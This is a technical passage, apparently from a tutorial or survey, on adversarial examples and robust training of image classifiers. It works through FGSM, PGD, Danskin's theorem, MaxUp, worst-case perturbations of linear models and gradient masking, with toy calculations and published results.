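Instead of a hard limit on each weight, the objective can charge for moving away from uniform weights. Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, subtract a penalty of 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The worst weights then have a simple form:

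q_i is proportional to exp(β × loss_i)

With β = 1, D receives 44% of the weight and A receives 17%. With β = 5, D receives 96% and A about 1%. As β approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary training.

Fidon and colleagues draw examples with these probabilities, using each example's last recorded loss to avoid recomputing all the losses. Unlike importance sampling, the method does not correct for the uneven sampling afterwards, because the uneven weights are part of the objective. When the loss on one example falls, the others become more likely to be drawn, and drawing them updates their recorded losses. Fidon and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently wide networks and small enough steps, training reaches a point where the gradient of the robust loss is close to zero.

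### Moving the data

For adversarial training, the weights stay at 1/N and each input can move anywhere within its ε-ball while keeping its label. One input's movement doesn't restrict another's, so the adversary can maximise each loss separately:

worst expected loss = (1/N) Σ max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of loss(x_i + δ_i, y_i)

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) builds its account of adversarial robustness around this min-max problem. It treats attacks as methods for the inner maximisation and adversarial training as a method for the outer minimisation. If the largest loss over the permitted perturbations of an input is small enough, none of them can make the model misclassify it.

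Reweighting cannot put weight on an input that is absent from the data, but Sinha and colleagues point out that sets of distributions based on Wasserstein distance include distributions with new inputs. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that the points of one must move to match the other. A limit on it restricts only the average movement, so an adversary can leave some points in place and move others a long way.

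Sinha and colleagues replace the limit with a price γ for movement. Each example then contributes:

max over x′ of [loss(x′, y) − γ × cost of moving x to x′]

Changing the label has infinite cost, so only the input moves. If the cost is the squared Euclidean distance and γ is 5, the toy points move by the following amounts:

| Point | Original loss | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.049 | 0.016 |
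| B | 0.201 | 0.069 |
| C | 0.127 | 0.042 |
| D | 0.974 | 0.248 |

D moves almost 16 times as far as A, because the same movement raises the loss more at D. The Wasserstein version combines features of both methods. It constructs new inputs, as adversarial training does, but makes most of its changes to examples that are already hard.

The penalty γ also makes the search easier. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, the expression in brackets has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it quickly. The corresponding search in a fixed ε-ball is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and put kinks in the loss. No efficient general method is known for NP-hard problems. But a high penalty permits only small movements, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate amounts of robustness.

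### Why training on the worst input can work

Adversarial training finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, holds it fixed and updates the weights with an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed input. Changing the weights can also change which perturbation is worst, so it isn't obvious that this step lowers the worst-case loss.

Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, covers this. Write L(w, δ) for the loss with weights w and perturbation δ, and δ* for the perturbation that maximises it. If δ* is the only maximiser and the loss is smooth in the weights, then:

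gradient of [max over δ of L(w, δ)] = gradient of L(w, δ*) with respect to w, holding δ* fixed

A small change in the weights changes the loss at δ* and may also shift the position of the maximum. The shift has no first-order effect on the maximum loss, because a small movement within the ball can improve on a maximum by only a negligible amount.

The theorem is easy to check at D with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The worst perturbation changes (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6, −0.1, 0.6) and raises the loss from 0.974 to 1.387. The probability of the wrong label there is 0.750, so the weight gradient is −0.750 times the perturbed input, or (−0.300, −0.450, 0.075, −0.450). For this linear model, the worst-case loss also has an explicit formula, ln(1 + exp(0.1 × Σ|w_j| − w·x)), and differentiating it with respect to the weights gives the same gradient.

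Mądry and colleagues made the stronger claim that when several perturbations are equally bad, a step against the gradient at any one of them reduces the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample in which such a step increases that loss, however small the step is.

A gradient step that lowers the loss at one worst-case perturbation can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose two perturbations, a and b, tie for the highest loss, and their loss gradients with respect to two weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step of −0.1 times the gradient at a changes the weights by (−0.1, −0.2). The loss at a falls by 0.5, but the loss at b rises by 0.3, so the worst-case loss rises by 0.3. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step of −0.1 times this average lowers both losses by 0.1.

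Mądry and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss rises in the direction of the gradient, then inferred that it falls in the opposite direction. That inference is valid for a smooth function, but a maximum over several perturbations can have a kink, like the absolute value function at zero, and rise in both directions.

The correct direction depends on all the maximisers, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains when applying the result to language models. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on this principle, but its practical advantage seems narrow. Their paper, *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, reports that the method gained robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a common step that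 rescales a network's internal values). The standard method still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they say current theory can't explain why.

### When the search misses the maximum

For deep networks, the inner search usually finds only an approximate maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem then "does not strictly apply", although adversarial training seems to work well in practice. Mądry and colleagues partly justify this by arguing that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region of the ball, so the theorem applies to an adversary confined to that region. Training against this adversary improves the network on the perturbation the search found, but the rest of the ball may still contain worse ones.

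How much this matters depends on how far the search falls short of the maximum. In the smooth problem with a large penalty on movement, Sinha and colleagues prove that stopping within a fixed amount of the maximum adds a fixed error to their convergence bound that doesn't build up over training. Without that structure, according to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a substantially suboptimal search can give a misleading gradient.

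In an extreme example on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network in three ways, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They tested each version against one-step FGSM and against 20-step PGD, which takes small gradient steps within that budget.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
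| On PGD examples (7 steps) | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples classified those examples more accurately than clean images, but it misclassified every test image perturbed with PGD. FGSM had produced such a restricted set of perturbations that the network could overfit to them. Mining from a fixed dataset doesn't have this problem in the same form, because a forward pass on every candidate identifies the hardest one exactly.

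Even a perfect search for the highest loss can miss a mistake when there are more than two classes. For example, one perturbation might give the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The loss is then 0.916, but the model still answers correctly. Another perturbation might give the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.50, which makes the answer wrong even though the loss is lower, at 0.799. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that attackers instead maximise the amount by which the highest wrong score exceeds the correct score. If the maximum over the ball is positive, the search has found an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists. The loss remains a reasonable objective for training, because a suitably scaled loss is an upper bound on the error.

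### MaxUp

MaxUp, a method that Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, introduced, is an intermediate case between mining and adversarial training. It makes several random variants of each training example, computes the loss on each with a forward pass, and trains only on the worst:

minimise over the weights: (1/N) Σ max over j = 1, …, m of loss(variant j of example i)

MaxUp looks for the hardest version of each example, as adversarial training does. It chooses from a finite list and needs no gradient with respect to the input, which is also true of OHEM. However, OHEM compares unrelated examples in a batch, whereas MaxUp compares variants of the same example.

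Gong and colleagues tested MaxUp mainly to improve clean accuracy. On ImageNet, they combined it with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. Training on the worst of four variants raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network from 78.6% to 78.9%, and that of the larger ResNet-101 from 79.83% to 80.26%. The gains were small but fairly consistent across the networks tested.

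MaxUp has a direct mathematical link to gradient search. If the variants are copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the expected worst loss is approximately:

loss(x) + c × (ℓ2 norm of the input gradient)

The constant c is σ times the expected maximum of m standard normal draws. Training on the average of the copies has no such term, because noise that raises the loss and noise that lowers it cancel to first order. Choosing the worst copy therefore penalises sensitivity to the input, although the algorithm never computes an input gradient.

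But sampling more copies approaches the true maximum slowly. The expected maximum is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so 250 times as many forward passes only triple the penalty.

In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) measured how often random variants of an image are hard for a network. They generated a million new digits from MNIST with small geometric changes and noise, and tested them on three trained networks. The networks misclassified only about 2.2% of them. Rozsa et al. therefore preferred to generate hard examples using gradients, and called the results "hard positives" because each altered image is supposed to keep its original class.

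### Where the analogy breaks down

The shared objective leaves out several practical differences.

| | Hard-example mining | MaxUp | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Observed | Random variant of an observed input | Constructed by search |
| Label | Annotated for that input | Copied, or mixed by a rule | Copied from the original |
| Search | Forward passes | Forward passes | Gradients with respect to the input |
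| Natural frequency | Present in the data | Depends on the variants | Possibly zero |
| Usual aim | Efficient, accurate training | Clean accuracy | Security against attack |

How often an input occurs naturally affects what training on it can achieve. Importance sampling's correction for hard examples would give zero weight to any constructed input that never occurs naturally. Lowering the loss on such an input may make the model more secure, but it is not guaranteed to improve accuracy on real data. Clean accuracy improved slightly in the two early MNIST experiments, but PGD training reduced it by almost eight percentage points for the large CIFAR-10 network.

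The aims also affect how much computation is worthwhile. Mining is useful only if it improves training enough to justify the extra computation, but a developer who wants security may accept slower training. Each gradient step in an attack requires a forward and a backward pass, so training with seven-step PGD takes roughly eight times as much computation per update as ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as efficient, but they were comparing it with training on random noise.

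### When the copied label is wrong

If ε is too large, the search can cross into another class and train the model on a false label.

Mądry and colleagues point out that if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each can change by up to 0.5 (ε = 0.5), an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. They mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That figure was possible only because the paper's tests relied on FGSM, which did not find the grey image.

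The labels can conflict at smaller budgets if two examples from different classes are close together. The toy points C and D have opposite labels, and no feature differs by more than 0.5. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, both can be moved to (0.25, 0.75, 0, 0.5). Adversarial training then requires this point to have both labels. If its score is s, the two losses are ln(1 + exp(s)) and ln(1 + exp(−s)), and their average is lowest at s = 0, where it equals ln 2 ≈ 0.693. So the average worst-case loss on C and D can't fall below ln 2, even though a linear classifier can separate the original points with a loss as close to zero as desired.

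A perturbed example can have a false label even if the balls around differently labeled examples don't overlap. The true boundary between two classes may lie much closer to one example than to the other, so a perturbation can change the true class before it reaches the midpoint. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ε = 0.25 is reasonable on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the altered digits. A perturbation of the same size could erase important detail in a low-contrast photograph.

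A more accurate model can make the problem worse. If the perturbation ball contains points that belong to another class, an accurate model assigns them to that class, so they have high loss under the label copied from the original example. The inner maximisation then favours these mislabelled points. Hard-example mining also favours mislabelled points, but those errors are already in the dataset, whereas the adversarial search creates them.

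Rozsa and colleagues tried to control this with a similarity score instead of a norm. They first align the altered image with the original, so that a slight rotation barely lowers the score, and then compare brightness, contrast and structure. They accept a hard positive only if its score is above a threshold. One FGSM perturbation changed a network's prediction for a goldfish to "starfish", but they rejected the image as too dissimilar. The right threshold varies with the network and the dataset, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the original label still applies, since a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8.

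## What makes a perturbation the hardest one of its size?

The exact solution to the inner maximisation is the perturbation in the ε-ball with the highest loss, so it is by definition the hardest perturbation of that size. This definition doesn't tell us what the perturbation looks like or how much more it raises the loss than a typical one. For a linear classifier, we can calculate both exactly, and the results hold approximately for deep networks.

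### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

A perturbation δ changes the score of a linear classifier from w·x to w·x + w·δ. The logistic loss rises whenever the margin falls, so the hardest perturbation with norm at most ε is the one whose w·δ moves the score furthest toward the wrong class.

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, gives the limit:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖p × ‖w‖r, where 1/p + 1/r = 1

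Here ‖δ‖p is the ℓp norm of δ, and ℓr is called the dual norm of ℓp. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Some perturbation always reaches the limit, so:

largest fall in margin = ε × dual norm of w

Under ℓ∞, each feature can change by at most ε, so its term in the sum w·δ can't exceed ε times the absolute value of its weight. The worst perturbation reaches this limit for every feature by moving each one the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin. Under ℓ1, the absolute changes to all the features can add up to at most ε. A change of a given size lowers the margin most on the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the worst perturbation changes only that feature. Under ℓ2, the worst perturbation is parallel to w.

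Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, derive a formula that covers every ℓp norm. For an input with label +1, the three common cases are as follows (for label −1, the signs reverse):

| Norm of δ | Worst perturbation | Largest fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | −ε × sign(w) | ε × sum of the absolute weights |
| ℓ2 | −ε × w / ‖w‖2 | ε × Euclidean length of w |
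| ℓ1 | ε on the feature with the largest absolute weight, against that weight's sign | ε × largest absolute weight |

Zhao points out that the same formula gives the distance to the decision boundary. This distance is the smallest ε at which the margin reaches zero, and it equals the margin divided by the dual norm of w.

### Attacking point B

Point B from the toy example has features (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), label +1 and a margin of 1.5. The weights (2, −1, 1, −2) have an ℓ1 norm of 6, an ℓ2 norm of about 3.16 and an ℓ∞ norm of 2. With ε = 0.3, the worst perturbations are:

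| Norm of δ | Perturbation | Fall in margin | New margin | New loss | ε needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3) | 1.8 | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.25 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.19, 0.09, −0.09, 0.19) | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.455 | 0.47 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.3, 0, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.341 | 0.75 |

Only the ℓ∞ attack changes the classifier's prediction. The ℓ1 solution isn't unique, because the first and last features have equally large weights. Putting the whole budget on the last feature, or splitting it between the two, also lowers the margin by 0.6.

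ℓ∞ attacks look strongest in the table mostly because a budget of 0.3 allows a much larger perturbation in ℓ∞ than in the other norms. The ℓ∞ perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.6 and an ℓ1 norm of 1.2. If the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks get those budgets, the order reverses. The ℓ2 attack then lowers the margin by 1.90 and the ℓ1 attack by 2.4, and both change the answer.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues recommend this kind of scaling in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). With n features, they multiply the ℓ∞ budget by n^(1/p) to get the ℓp budget, which keeps the typical change per pixel the same. For four features, the factors are 2 for ℓ2 and 4 for ℓ1, as in the example. They argue that, with this scaling, vulnerability grows with dimension at the same rate under every ℓp norm.

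None of this settles which norm is right. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for three measures of size (ℓ2, ℓ∞ and the number of changed pixels) but did not choose among them because none perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

### From the linear case to FGSM

A deep network's loss is not a function of a single linear score, but over a small enough region it is close to linear in the input. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Then:

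loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ

Maximising g·δ over the ball is the problem already solved for w, with g in its place. For the ℓ∞ norm, the solution is:

δ = ε × sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε times the dual norm of g, which for an ℓ∞ attack is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

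At B, the input gradient is −0.182 × w, so its signs are opposite to the weights' and FGSM finds exactly the worst perturbation. With ε = 0.3, the linear approximation gives a rise in loss of 0.3 × 0.182 × 6 = 0.328, but the actual rise is 0.653, from 0.201 to 0.854, because the logistic loss gets steeper as the margin falls. With ε = 0.03, the predicted rise is 0.033 and the actual rise is 0.035. The linear approximation can therefore give the right direction even when ε is large enough that it badly underestimates the rise in loss.

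Goodfellow and colleagues tested the case where FGSM is exact by training a logistic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% on FGSM versions with ε = 0.25. For a linear model, the worst perturbation depends on the input's label but not its pixels, so every 3 received the same perturbation and every 7 received its negative. The perturbation, printed as an image, had no obvious connection to the shape of either digit.

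They expected the attack to work on deep networks too, because designers choose components such as ReLU units partly because their nearly linear behaviour makes training easier. In their best-known example, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph of a panda. The MNIST network described earlier gave its wrong answers on FGSM digits an average probability of 97.6%.

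### Worst-case and random perturbations

Random noise of the same size does far less harm. Suppose noise adds either 0.3 or −0.3 to each of B's four features. Of the 16 possible sign patterns, six lower the margin, six raise it and four leave it unchanged. Only the pattern that FGSM finds changes the classifier's answer. The average loss over all 16 is 0.269, not much above the unaltered point's loss of 0.201.

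Drawing patterns at random takes 47 draws for a 95% chance of finding the harmful one, whereas the gradient gives it in a single step. If the noise can take any value between −0.3 and 0.3, the points that change the answer fill only one corner of the ε-ball, 1/1,536 of its volume. A 95% chance of landing there takes about 4,600 random draws.

The gap widens with the number of features. Suppose there are n of them and all the weights have the same absolute value, a. The worst perturbation changes each feature's contribution to the score by εa in the same direction, for a total of εan. Under random signs, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero, and because the variances of independent terms add up, its standard deviation is εa√n. Therefore:

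worst-case change / standard deviation of the random change = √n

| Input | Number of features | √n |
|---|---|---|
| Toy example | 4 | 2 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 28 |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 |

Unequal weights lower the ratio. It is 1.9 for the toy weights, and it would be close to 1 for a classifier that relied almost entirely on one feature.

With a ratio of 28, random sampling has almost no chance of finding the worst case. Suppose the worst perturbation for some MNIST digit removes twice the margin. A random pattern then changes the answer only if more than three quarters of its 784 signs match those of the worst perturbation. The chance of that is less than one in 10^42.

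Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from the formula εan that vulnerability can grow in proportion to the number of features. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct this, noting that a is not constant. To keep a unit's output at a stable scale, developers usually start training with smaller weights when the unit has more inputs, scaling them roughly as 1/√n. The worst-case change then grows as √n, while the typical random change does not grow. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √n growth for a wide class of networks before training. In their experiments it persisted after training, though strong regularisation (penalties that limit how sharply a network responds to its input) weakened and eventually removed it.

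Dimension also affects how much accuracy a model must give up to be robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* analyzes this tradeoff for linear regression on Gaussian data. When the model has to withstand all but a small, fixed fraction of perturbations, the drop in accuracy shrinks to zero as the dimension grows. The drop does not disappear if the model has to withstand every perturbation, so in this setting the rare worst cases account for what remains.

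### Evidence from trained networks

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with Gaussian noise of the same size. One of their small MNIST networks misclassified 2.0% of unaltered test digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised this to 2.2%, and adversarial changes of about that size raised it to 100%. In their more extreme comparison, described earlier, adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero, while noise roughly 16 times as large left about half the digits correctly classified. The linear theory suggests a factor of 28 for images with 784 pixels, which is the same order of magnitude, although that figure assumes two classes and equal weights.

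*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that for linear classifiers, random noise must be about √n times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the answer, where n is the number of input dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. They measure length with the ℓ2 norm. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary, so the noise must be much longer to cross it.

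Perturbations can also be partly random. An attacker picks a random subspace with m of the n dimensions and finds the shortest successful perturbation within it. The theory predicts a length of √(n/m) times the unrestricted worst case. If m is 1% of n, the perturbation is only 10 times as long as the worst case and may still be invisible in a large photograph.

Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on 1,000 images for each of four networks, two trained on small images and two on ImageNet. At 1% of the dimensions, the measured lengths averaged between 1.04 and 1.10 times the predicted ones, which is good evidence for the partly random case. For a single random direction, the theory fixes the factor of √n only up to a fairly wide constant. The flatness of the boundaries is also less certain, because the researchers judged it from two-dimensional slices and considered a direct measurement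 too difficult.

In another demonstration, the subspace consisted of small copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes. A faint combination of these words, invisible in the altered photograph, made a network label the photograph "pineapple".

These results bear on a disagreement about why random sampling misses adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" and speculated that they might be scattered among ordinary inputs as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they fill broad regions, which a perturbation can reach if it is large enough and points sufficiently along the gradient. When they moved a digit steadily in the FGSM direction, the network's wrong answers were stable over long stretches. The success of attacks in random subspaces also fits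 this second view better. On this view, the harmful region may be large, but random noise still fails because almost every direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

### Hardest for which model, and under which label?

The worst perturbation for one model may be fairly mild for another. Szegedy and colleagues tested perturbed digits that one network always misclassified on two other networks. A network of a different size trained on the same data misclassified 26.2% of them, and one of the same size trained on a separate half of the data misclassified 5.9%. Random noise of the same size gave error rates of only 2.6% and 2.4%, so part of the difficulty transferred. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%.

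Hardness also depends on the label used to compute the loss, which for a perturbed input is a copy of the original's. Suppose that in the toy example, the true label is +1 whenever 5x₁ − 2x₂ − 2x₄ is positive. This rule agrees with the labels of all four points, and B's true score is 2.5. Two of the points within 0.3 of B are:

| Point | Model's score | True score | Is the model wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
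| (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3) | −0.3 | −0.2 | No |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3) | −0.1 | 0.3 | Yes |

The point in the first row is the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of B. It has the highest loss under the copied label of +1, but its true label has changed to −1, so the model classifies it correctly. The point in the second row has a lower loss, but the model does misclassify it.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate the two cases mathematically. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer without changing the true score. For linear models, such a perturbation must be perpendicular to the true weights. The largest fall in margin is then ε times the dual norm of what remains of w after subtracting the best-fitting multiple of the true weights. At B, this reduces the largest fall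 from 1.8 to 0.72, so no consistent attack exists with ε = 0.3.

The condition is strict enough to exclude the genuine mistake in the table, where the true score falls from 2.5 to 0.3 without changing sign. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore treat their measure as a lower limit on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and ordinary robust error as an upper limit.

In their model with Gaussian inputs of fixed typical length, a random classifier that is imperfectly aligned with the true weights also becomes vulnerable to consistent attacks on almost every input as the number of features grows. This holds for a fixed ε under any ℓp norm with p above 1. Adversarial examples in high dimension are therefore not just an artefact of copied labels.

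### When the loss surface curves

FGSM uses the gradient at the original input and assumes that it stays roughly the same across the ball. Roth and colleagues note that a ReLU network's outputs are exactly linear as long as the same units stay active. A larger perturbation, however, switches some units on or off. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions matched their experiments closely, but the approximation can still fall well short of the maximum. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier, PGD, which recomputes the gradient after each small step, found many mistakes that FGSM missed.

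Training can make the linear approximation less accurate. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes defences that shrink the gradient at the training points but leave the loss sharply curved nearby. The linear formula multiplies ε by the size of the gradient, so it then predicts almost no increase in loss, even if the loss climbs steeply a short distance away. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its gradients have become uninformative.

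### Harder inputs outside the ball

A slightly rotated or shifted photograph looks natural to a person but can lie far outside the usual ε-ball, because moving an edge between black and white by one pixel changes the pixel values along it by the full range from 0 to 1.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image in each direction. They compared several ways of choosing the rotation and shift, including an exhaustive search over a grid of 775 combinations. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks:

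| Choice of rotation and shift | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random draw | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst on the grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

When an attacker could only rotate and shift images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did no better than a single random draw, and ten random draws did much better. This is the reverse of the usual result for pixel perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the loss, which has many low peaks as the image turns and shifts. The number of dimensions probably matters too. An attacker who can change only the angle and two shifts can cover the possibilities by sampling, so gradients lose the advantage they have with thousands of pixels.

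Adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations gave little or no protection. Under the grid search, a network trained this way was 6.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% accurate on MNIST, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network on MNIST. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel perturbations with rotations, the losses in accuracy roughly added up, which suggests that the two exploit largely separate weaknesses.

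## Does gradient search really find the hardest perturbation?

For a linear classifier, a single gradient step finds the hardest perturbation exactly. A deep network's loss is not linear in its input, so gradient search has no such guarantee. It usually seems to come close to the maximum loss on networks trained with PGD, but it has fallen far short of it on many other defences.

### Projected gradient descent

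Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard search. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, one run works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ε-ball around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every feature by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a feature is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection. For images, also move back any pixel value that has left the valid range.
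5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For example, with ε = 0.3, a feature that starts at 0.5 must stay between 0.2 and 0.8, so the attack clips a step to 0.85 back to 0.8. An attacker can also rerun the search from other random starting points and keep the result with the highest loss.

The name "projected gradient descent" is confusing because the attack uses gradient ascent to increase the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative loss, which is equivalent.

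### Local maxima and restarts

Gradient search can stop at a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but lower than at some other point in the ball. Suppose the perturbation is a single number δ between −1 and 1, and the loss falls linearly from 4 at δ = −1 to 0.8 at δ = −0.2, then rises linearly to 2 at δ = 1. A search that starts at δ = 0 moves right, because the loss rises in that direction, and stops at δ = 1 with a loss of 2 instead of the maximum of 4.

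A search that starts to the left of −0.2 reaches the higher peak. That region has length 0.8 and the whole interval has length 2, so a uniformly random start finds the peak 40% of the time. The probability that every start misses it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, with five independent starts and 0.6% with ten. Restarts help much less when few starting points lead to the highest peak. If only one in 1,000 did, an attacker would need about 3,000 starts for a 95% chance of finding it.

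Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of more steps and more starts on an MNIST network that they had trained with PGD. The budget was ε = 0.3, and they list these accuracies:

| Attack | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | – | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

The last attack uses 50 times as many gradient steps as the 40-step attack with one start, and it lowers the measured accuracy by another 3.9 percentage points. Step size may explain part of the difference. If each step is 0.01, the size used in training, 40 steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4. The perturbation ball is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near one side can't reach the other.

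### Evidence that PGD comes close

In another experiment, Mądry and colleagues took five test examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points, until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each example were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

The runs ended at peaks about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped between them. The ball therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of similar height, much as training a network can end at many different sets of weights with similar loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

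"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges that its experiment can't exclude isolated peaks with a much higher loss. If 100,000 random starts all miss such a peak, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.003% of starting points lead to it. But in high dimensions, a wide region can be a tiny share of the ball of allowed perturbations. A region that spans 98% of the ball's width in each of 784 dimensions fills only about one ten-millionth of its volume.

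Clustering of the final losses is also weak evidence if the gradients are uninformative. If the gradient were zero almost everywhere, no run would get far from its starting point, and the final losses could be similar but all far below the maximum.

### Gradient masking

Many published defences turned out to have uninformative gradients. Suppose the toy classifier first rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a feature usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. Yet the classifier is as vulnerable as before. Changing B from (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3) still gives a score of −0.3 and the wrong answer, because rounding doesn't affect these values.

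Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause this problem, and an attack for each:

- The defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the network normally but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In the toy example, treating rounding as if it did nothing restores the original gradient and gives the worst perturbation at once.
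- The defence is random, so a gradient from one run may point the wrong way. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- The defence passes the input through a long chain of computations, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that the gradient does not have to pass through the chain.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets set in the defences' own papers. Without any added adversarial training, the six had accuracies between 0% and 9% under attack, and the seventh had 55%. PGD training, one of the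 two defences that did not rely on masked gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
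- The attack sometimes fails even with an unlimited budget.

None of these five signs could appear if the gradient attack always found the maximum. For instance, a larger ball contains the smaller one, so its maximum can't be lower. But a defence can show none of the signs and still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five signs aren't a conclusive test.

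### Label leaking

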